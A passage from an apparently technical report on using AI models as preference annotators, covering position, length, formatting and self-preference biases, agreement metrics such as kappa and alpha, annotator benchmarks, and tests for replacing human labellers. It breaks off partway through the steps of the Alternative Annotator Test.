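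Newer models also vary widely in position bias. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested their 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. A model without position bias would pick each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 picked its favoured position 58% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 59%, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, 69%. Swapping the order changed 17% of the median model's verdicts on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels reflect objective correctness, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. The figures might be different with reasoning switched on.

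A model can also favour different positions in different tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 29 questions repeatedly, and its majority verdict favoured the first response on 21 of them. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model on summaries. In 329 comparisons where the order affected its verdict, it favoured the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 such comparisons and the first in one, although it had only a slight position bias on MT-Bench. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the task and prompt that will be used for labelling.

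Recent large models still sometimes change their verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped. *mimeo* (2026) reports the share of pairs on which a model reached the same verdict in both orders, with ties allowed. Across four tests, this share ranged from 54% to 88% for Claude Opus 5, from 60% to 93% for Grok 4.6 and from 54% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Terra Pro. In *WARP* (2026), which counts inconsistent verdicts as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.2 on as many as 71%, though the responses in some of those pairs may have been equally good.

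Showing a model two copies of the same text is a poor test of position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five models and found almost no position bias. But when the study swapped the order of responses in real pairs from MT-Bench and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that identical texts always tied, and that order mattered only when one response included what looked like citations. Identical texts are easy to judge as equal, but position has more room to affect the verdict when the texts differ and the choice is hard.

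Written verdicts can't be averaged like probabilities, so developers need a rule for combining the verdicts from the two answer orders. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, record a tie if the two orders produce opposite winners. If one order produces a winner and the other a tie, they keep the winner. Soumik records a tie in both cases.

Such ties can throw away correct labels. Soumik found that swapping lowered the accuracy of all five models by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, and where every tie counted as a mistake. On MT-Bench, where people could also call a tie, swapping raised agreement slightly for all five models, though the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 63.5% to 68.2%). A better prompt reduces the number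 of ties. When Soumik combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 33% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people reached 69.5%, up from 58.0% with a minimal prompt and no swap.

### Length and formatting

Soumik also tested whether models favor longer or formatted responses, using pairs that should tie. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In other pairs, the content was the same, but one version was plain prose and the other used Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the model always picked the longer or formatted version.

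| Annotator | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three models favoured padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly against it. All five could recognise when extra length was useful. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and the models picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

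Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign of length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models, including the three that favoured padding in Soumik's test. They caution that this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring the bias. Soumik's pairs are better evidence on padding, because length in ordinary pairs varies with accuracy and relevance, which can mask its effect. But a single model wrote all the padding, so the exact scores may not carry over to other text.

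Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five models. A preference for Markdown could be legitimate if it made the answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They picked the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and the other four models between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few for a precise human figure, but the gap between 57% and 97% is far too large to be chance. Reasoning first reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends giving all responses the same formatting before the model sees them, or telling the model to ignore formatting.

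When researchers compare finished systems, they can correct the win rate for length afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this with the choices of human evaluators, who can also be swayed by length. Summaries from their RLAIF model averaged 164 characters, while those from the model they started with averaged 132. They fitted a logistic regression, which in this case has the form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × length of A / length of B)))

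The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to the evaluators' choices. Setting the length ratio to 1 then gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the RLAIF model's win rate from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its lead over 50% was associated with length. The correction is reliable only if the formula accurately describes the effect of length. It also adjusts for useful detail and padding alike, so if longer summaries won because they covered more of the original post, it removes a real advantage.

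This method corrects a win rate but not the individual labels used for training. For those, it's safer to make the responses similar in length before labelling. Laurito and colleagues had to do this in an experiment with scientific abstracts, because without a word limit the AI-written ones were two to three times as long as the human ones.

### Preference for the model's own text

An AI annotator may favour its own responses. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's responses are often better. Chen and colleagues therefore used maths, code and multiple-choice problems with known answers, and looked at pairs in which only one response was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, picked its own maths solution, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

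That 86% could reflect favouritism, but a model that can't solve a problem may also find a plausible wrong solution convincing, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the annotator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the annotator picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring its own work.

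In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 54% and the substitutes about 34%, so a 20-point preference for its own work remained, though on only 20 problems. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong solutions 33% and the substitutes 38%, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries a probability 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries.

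Some self-preference remained under the control. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, it was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, they found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen models worse. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

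Models may also favour AI-written text in general. Laurito and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write descriptions of 109 products and abstracts for 100 scientific papers. Several models then chose between the human and AI versions as if they were recommending a product or a paper, with each pair shown in both orders. Human research assistants judged the texts without knowing who had written them.

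GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 87% to 88% of the time, while people preferred that description 28% of the time. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which had written none of the texts, chose GPT-4's descriptions between 79% and 96% of the time, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. With abstracts, GPT-4 chose its own version 77% of the time, compared with 60% for people. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts, so the product result is stronger evidence of bias, although the human sample was small.

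GPT-4 also picked whichever product came first about 75% of the time. This position bias can hide another bias even when researchers show each pair in both orders. Laurito and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content and chooses AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. AI text wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, which makes the model's strong preference for AI text look weak.

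### Preference leakage

A model can also favour text from another model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of responses. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two standard sets of questions.

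Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that annotator j gives to the student of model i. The average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j) is AVG(i, j). The leakage score for two models is:

½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini also gives its own student 60%. Each student then gets 60% from one annotator and 40% from the other, an average of 50%. Both terms are (60 − 50) / 50, so the score is 20%.

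For GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual score was 23.6% with one kind of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. The score measures how far two annotators differ and misses any bias they share, so a score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the annotator and the model that wrote the training data:

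| Writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The annotator itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the annotator's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but an older or newer series | 2.8% |

All these students learned from the large models' text. In a separate test, Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written data and then used DPO with preference labels from the large models, and the score fell to 5.2%. Labels alone seem to cause much less leakage than text does, but a developer who trains and evaluates with the same annotator should still expect some inflation in the scores.

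Much of the effect comes from style. The annotators could not reliably recognise their students' responses, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written a response with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation and using others for training, but warns that bias may persist because different companies' models learn from overlapping data. Li and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards its students. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the responses didn't help, and having it reason helped slightly. Calibrating its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap between errors in the students' favour and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3.

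### Repeated votes and panels

If a model's errors vary randomly from one query to the next, averaging more labels reduces them. A bias goes the same way every time, so averaging leaves it in place. For n independent labels of the same pair, the expected squared error of their average is:

b² + σ² / n

Here b is the bias and σ² is the variance of the random error. If b is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, one label has an expected squared error of 0.10 and the average of nine has 0.02. Averaging more labels can't bring the expected squared error below 0.01, the square of the bias.

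Qwen 3 8B is an extreme case. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same queries, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, even though it chose the answer in its favoured position 69% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers helps because it reverses the direction of the bias, while asking again in the same order would just repeat it.

The same difference matters when a reward model learns from many pairs. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response and a developer flips 20% of the labels at random, much as AlpacaFarm did. The labels still favour that response 74% of the time, so the reward model ranks the two responses correctly but learns a smaller gap between them. If the annotator favours Markdown, however, labelling another 100,000 pairs only teaches the reward model that preference more precisely.

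Repeated sampling can even make labels worse. When Lee and colleagues used a single chain of reasoning for each pair, produced without random sampling, the labels agreed with human raters 78.0% of the time. Averaging the labels from 16 sampled chains lowered agreement to 76.2% at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and 72.8% at a high one. Using four samples instead of 16 changed the result by at most 0.4 points. If random error were the main problem, 16 samples should have done clearly better than four. Lee's team suspects that random sampling produced worse reasoning, which averaging can't repair. Averaging did help Bai's team slightly, so the effect probably depends on the model and task.

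A panel of different models can cancel biases that its members don't share, such as each model's preference for its own text. But models also make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces the error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

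Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, used GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 to choose between corrections of ungrammatical sentences. On pairs with human labels, the models matched people 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time. Their majority vote matched people 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. When all three models agreed, their choice matched the human label 83.1% of the time.

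The team therefore kept only unanimous pairs for training. To check this filter, four people judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 on which the models had split two to one. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner for 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. The models' choice matched that consensus in 24 of the 31 (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 (57.9%). The difference of about 20 points has a standard error of 14 points, so it could be chance, although agreement with the existing human labels was also higher on unanimous pairs.

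Keeping only the pairs on which all the models agree removes uncertain labels better than it removes shared biases. Three models that all favour Markdown will agree on the formatted answer. The filter also removes many pairs on which people disagree, so the reward model is trained on few close comparisons.

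## Measuring agreement between AI and human labels

The obvious way to check an AI annotator is to have people label some of the same pairs and compute the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where the AI and human labels match. This rate is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it depends on how many labels would match by chance and how often people agree with one another.

### Three measures and one example

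Suppose people and an AI annotator each label the same 200 pairs of responses. In every pair, one response is longer than the other, and ties aren't allowed.

| | AI prefers longer | AI prefers shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer longer | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| People prefer shorter | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The labels match on 110 + 30 = 140 of the 200 pairs, so the agreement rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way.

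Many of those matches would occur even if the AI never read the responses. People prefer the longer response 60% of the time and the AI does so 80% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, both would pick the longer response in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs and the shorter one in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, which makes 56% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement has moved from that level towards 100%:

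κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.32

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 30%. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 400 would differ. Since 280 of them favour the longer response, this is 42%, and alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.29. For two raters and unordered labels, kappa and alpha are only approximately equal, although Norman and colleagues write that they coincide. The calculation of kappa allows for the AI picking longer responses more often than people do, while alpha is based on one shared rate and comes out lower when the rates differ. Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing labels and numerical scores.

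None of these figures shows which way the AI errs. In 50 of the 60 disagreements, the AI preferred the longer response and people preferred the shorter one. An annotator that gets a random 30% of the pairs wrong would also have an agreement rate of 70%, with a kappa of 0.39, but only about 24 of its 60 errors would favour the longer response. The AI's labels would teach a reward model to overvalue length, while the random errors would mostly make it less certain. With 200 pairs, kappa has a margin of error of about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish the two annotators reliably. The 50-to-10 split is stronger evidence of a length bias, because it would occur less than once in a million times if errors were equally likely in both directions.

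The four counts are therefore worth publishing along with any summary figure. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares three summary figures, correlation, kappa and alpha, on the same human ratings and finds that they show similar patterns but reveal little about the source of the disagreement.

### When each measure misleads

The agreement rate makes an annotator look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. In the example, a program that always picked the longer response would match people 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI labels with those of three experts on 100 items. GPT-5 Thinking matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56%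 for GPT-5 Thinking and 64% for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini picked the more common label more often. With only 100 items, though, even this gap in kappa could be luck.

Kappa, by contrast, can make an accurate annotator look worse when one label is rare. An annotator that correctly labels 95% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the responses are harmful, but 0.63 if only 5% are. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

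Basic kappa is also too strict for scores, because it treats a 4 from a person and a 5 from the model as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. *PsychoSafe* (2026) partly attributes low kappas on two criteria, scored from 1 to 5, to this strictness. The chosen model came within one point of the first human rater on 74% of responses for one criterion and 82% for the other. Weighted versions of kappa, and alpha with a suitable measure of distance, count near misses as partial agreement.

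Alpha can depend heavily on one person when the panel is small. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three examiners and three models on 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. The models' alpha was 2.1 times the examiners'. Without one examiner, the other two had an alpha of 0.76, within the models' range of 0.73 to 0.80. Removing three contested answers instead of the examiner raised the examiners' alpha to 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the models.

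### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

An AI annotator can't match every human label, because people disagree with one another. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response in a pair. Two randomly chosen raters give the same label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so an AI annotator that matches a random rater 68% of the time agrees with raters as often as another person would. Agreement between AI and human labels is therefore easier to interpret next to agreement among people. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), the AI annotator had an average kappa of 0.65 with human experts, while the experts had an average kappa of 0.70 with one another.

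An AI annotator can, however, agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If it always picked the more popular response, it would match a random rater 80% of the time, 12 points above the rate at which two raters agree. The difference would arise only because individual raters sometimes pick the less popular response.

A majority vote is easier to match than one person's label, because two raters outvote a single dissenter. If each person independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, the majority of three raters picks it about 90% of the time. An annotator that always picks the popular response would then agree with one person 80% of the time and with the majority about 90% of the time. For an annotator that picks it only 80% of the time, as each person does, agreement would rise from 68% to 74%. An AI's agreement with a majority should therefore be compared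 with how often a person matches a majority of other people.

Even when an AI agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, its labels may be worse for training, because a single model's errors are more likely to be biased in the same direction than the errors of many different people.

### MT-Bench and UltraFeedback

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for using GPT-4 as an annotator. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the team counted a tie when its verdict changed with the order.

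Cui and colleagues ran a similar check for UltraFeedback. Three students each judged the same 400 pairs, marking each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. The table compares the two studies, using the first-question figures for MT-Bench.

| Comparison | GPT-4 and one person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| MT-Bench, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
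| UltraFeedback, ties counted | 59.7% | 56.1% | 33% |

On MT-Bench's follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties were counted, and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. With ties excluded, the figures were 85% and 82%. Zheng and colleagues report "over 80% agreement" in their abstract, which is true only with ties excluded. The 85% covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the rest, the person, GPT-4 or both recorded a tie, and the published percentages imply that they agreed on only about a third of those.

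UltraFeedback's 59.7% should therefore be compared with MT-Bench's 66%, not its 85%. People also agreed with each other less often on UltraFeedback's pairs, so those pairs were probably harder. The 56.1% in the table is the average of the three agreement rates between students. The averages Cui and colleagues report for each student are slightly higher because they include agreement with GPT-4.

GPT-4 matched the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones, but almost any annotator that does better than chance should agree more often with a majority than with individuals. Comparing GPT-4 with the students is more informative. Each student matched the majority of the other three judges, including GPT-4, between 60% and 63% of the time, at least five percentage points below GPT-4's rate.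 For a later analysis, the team removed pairs on which the three students all gave different verdicts. If they did so here too, some of the rise to 68.6% comes from dropping the hardest pairs.

On MT-Bench, comparing GPT-4 with the majority vote instead of individual votes raised its agreement only from 66% to 67% with ties and left it at 85% without them. This is probably because there were 1,343 comparisons with individual votes and 821 with a majority, or about 1.6 votes per majority, so the "majority" was often one person. Individual people matched the majority 81% of the time with ties and 90% without, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the upper limit for GPT-4. They don't mention excluding a person's own vote from the majority, and if they included it, this limit is too high.

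Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's explanation whenever the model disagreed with their vote. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The team suggests that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but its explanations may also have led some people to abandon good judgements. The experiment can't distinguish between these effects.

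### Ties, easy pairs and confident raters

Excluding ties can hide differences between annotators. Zheng and colleagues also tested models on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the voter 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 54%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 83%. The gap narrowed because GPT-3.5 had more ties, and those pairs were left out.

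Ties also seem to explain most of the large gap between match rate and kappa in Norman and colleagues' results. Their 21 models matched people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues left ties out of the match rate and appear to have kept them in kappa, so the two numbers cover different sets of pairs. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). But with chance at a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.51 would require agreement of about 67%, which is close to GPT-4's figure with ties counted.

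Easy pairs raise agreement too. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched people about 70% of the time when the two models that wrote the answers were about equally good, and nearly 100% when one was far better. A team can get a high agreement rate by including a weak model among the systems it compares.

Many studies also remove uncertain human judgements before measuring agreement. Raters on MT-Bench could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) kept only the Chatbot Arena votes in which the rater picked a winner, which removed 27% of the votes remaining at that stage. AlpacaFarm hired only raters whose answers often matched the researchers' own. Such filters tend to raise human-human agreement and may also raise human-AI agreement.

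For these reasons, a study needs to measure agreement between its own human annotators. *MindTailor* (2026), which concerns emotional support, uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as reference points. Its three AI annotators agreed with one another on 66% to 76% of pairs with ties included and 82% to 91% with ties excluded. These figures are higher than MT-Bench's, but neither set measures how often two people would agree on which response offers better emotional support.

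### The DPO human study

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where they used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts and checked its judgements against those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students. The baseline was a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled at its best temperature. The researchers compared its summaries with those of a DPO model, a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and the same PPO model at a high temperature, which made its summaries much worse. One GPT-4 prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked which was more concise.

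| | DPO | Fine-tuning only | PPO, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

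Rafailov's team concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. The table supports this, but chance could account for much of the 87% agreement between people. They preferred the high-temperature summary only 17% of the time, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. In the DPO comparison, chance agreement between people was 51%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.54 for the high-temperature comparison and 0.28 for the DPO comparison.

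For DPO, the simple prompt matched individual human choices slightly more often than the concise one, 70% against 67%, although a gap that small could be due to chance. But the simple prompt gave DPO a win rate of 47% against PPO, while people preferred DPO 58% of the time. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that DPO was slightly worse than PPO. The team chose the concise prompt for its main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

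The fine-tuning column is a real example of the 200-pair case. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and people disagreed on 23% of 122 comparisons, or about 28. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 16 points higher with human labels, so in about 24 of those 28 the person must have preferred the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 must have preferred PPO. The 77% agreement rate doesn't show this imbalance, but readers can calculate it when a paper also reports both win rates.

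### A test with little human agreement

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, ran their own check of GPT-4 by showing people 200 pairs of texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests and asking which text in each pair would do more to persuade readers that the United States should support Hong Kong. Thirty online workers supplied 600 labels, about three per pair. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that is nearly the same as alpha when the labels are unordered and none are missing.

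Kappa was 0.170 between people, 0.219 between people and GPT-4, and 0.192 between GPT-4 and the majority. Lin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was "a reasonable surrogate for human annotators" and used it to compare their training methods.

If the two labels were about equally common, these kappas correspond to agreement rates of 58.5%, 61% and 60%, compared with 50% for coin flips. GPT-4's rate is about 2.5 percentage points higher than people's. Lin and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 200 pairs each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

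The low agreement among people is a bigger problem for their conclusion. It could mean that the texts were about equally persuasive, that readers respond to different arguments, or that some workers didn't read carefully. In each case, human agreement is so low that an annotator can match it while knowing very little about what people prefer.

If GPT-4's labels reflected a preference that people share, they should normally match the majority more often than they match individuals. In the simplest model, where the same share of people prefers the popular text in every pair, GPT-4's kappa with the majority should have been about 0.31. The reported figure is 0.192, which is lower than its kappa with individuals. The expected gain is smaller if people agree strongly on a few pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the margin of error is wide. The result therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 was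 a poor annotator, but the study gives little reason to think it was a good one. Ten or twenty labels per pair would have shown whether people shared a preference, and a formal replacement test could then have compared GPT-4 with individual raters.

### Single labels and rankings of systems

An annotator can be wrong about many pairs and still rank systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 40% of prompts, and an annotator gets a random 30% of labels wrong. The annotator will pick X on 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of prompts, so with enough prompts, Y still ranks higher.

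The biased annotator from the 200-pair example also had 70% agreement, but it can reverse the ranking. It picked the longer response in 92% of the pairs where people preferred the longer one, and in 62.5% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter one. If X always writes the longer response and people prefer X on only 40% of prompts, this annotator will prefer X on 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 74% of them.

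Han and Kim tested both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, seeing the two answers in both orders. Han and Kim then ranked the systems by the human votes and by each model's verdicts. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each model ranked in the opposite order from the human votes.

| Annotator | Kappa with votes | System pairs in the wrong order |
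|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

All the kappas are low, partly because the models could call ties but the remaining human votes included none, so every tie counted as a mismatch. Yet the two best models ranked the systems almost exactly as people did. Of the 23 system pairs where the human votes clearly favoured one side, both models favoured the same side in 22. For those 22 pairs, 25 model verdicts were usually enough to identify the winner, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

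Luna's ranking was not much better than chance, possibly because Luna ran with reasoning switched off. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than voters did, and adding more verdicts didn't correct that. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters placed it seventh. The larger Claude models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than voters do, but Han and Kim didn't test this.

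Before the study, the researchers predicted that rankings would agree well despite low agreement on single votes, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67. So a ranking can still be good when kappa is low, but that can't be assumed.

A second AI annotator is a weak substitute for human votes here. Flash-Lite and Haiku come from different companies, but both were wrong about the same system pair. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 test in which twelve models judged 1,460 Arena comparisons. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, though some of the disagreement may come from voters' odd choices rather than AI error.

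*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI labelers disagree with people, and give inconsistent verdicts when asked again, largely on close pairs, and that these pairs often matter least for recovering a human ranking. This argument is reasonable when the systems differ a lot in quality. It helps less when a developer compares two versions of the same model, because nearly every pair is close.

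An average over several test sets can also hide errors. Cui and colleagues compared their trained model with older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts. Its average win rate was 64.3% when people judged the responses and 67.3% when GPT-4 did, a gap of only 3 points. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points below the human one on one set (57.1% against 68.1%) and almost 15 points above it on another (61.0% against 46.3%).

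In July 2026, Arena, a major public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, introduced AutoEval, which uses automatic scores to rate and rank models that don't yet have enough human votes.

### Annotator benchmarks

Several benchmarks test AI annotators on pairs of responses with fixed labels. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It was designed for reward models but can also test prompted annotators. On *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored only 56.6% overall when prompted to write its own answer before judging.

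Recent models do far better. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured match rates of 83% to 96% on RewardBench and 65% to 96% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%. GPT-4o's score was ten points higher than in 2024, but the prompt was different, and scores depend on the prompt as well as the model.

MT-Bench no longer separates strong models well. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench probably separates models poorly because its labels are individual preferences, which even a perfect annotator could match only part of the time. JudgeBench's labels reflect correctness, so a model can approach 100%, but a high score doesn't show that it matches people's preferences.

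*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with new prompts written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on it, partly because of the format. Most of the 1,865 cases have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50% (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). If an annotator prefers the good response to any single bad one 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it would pick the good response out of all four only 61% of the time (0.85³). *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the 102 cases that test ties, so its scores aren't directly comparable with results on the full benchmark.

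Benchmark scores don't always predict how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues, however, report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with later performance. Both results concern trained reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about models that developers prompt for labels.

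## Deciding whether an AI annotator can replace a human one

Statisticians offer developers two ways to decide whether to stop paying people for labels, because a kappa of 0.46 or an agreement rate of 70% isn't enough to decide. A replacement test compares the AI with the people it would replace and gives a yes or no answer. A correction method assumes the AI is biased, measures the bias on a small set of human labels, and subtracts it from the result.

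### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that researchers have no agreed score at which an AI annotator becomes good enough. Their test sets the bar at the level of the people a team could otherwise hire. It has six steps:

1. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The tester sets one person aside, say Ana, and works out for each item what share of the other people chose the same label as the AI, and what share chose the same label as Ana.
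3. The AI scores a point on every item where its share is at least as high as Ana's, and Ana scores a point where hers is at least as high as the AI's. Both score when they tie.
4. Dividing the points by the number of items gives two rates, ρ(AI) and ρ(Ana).
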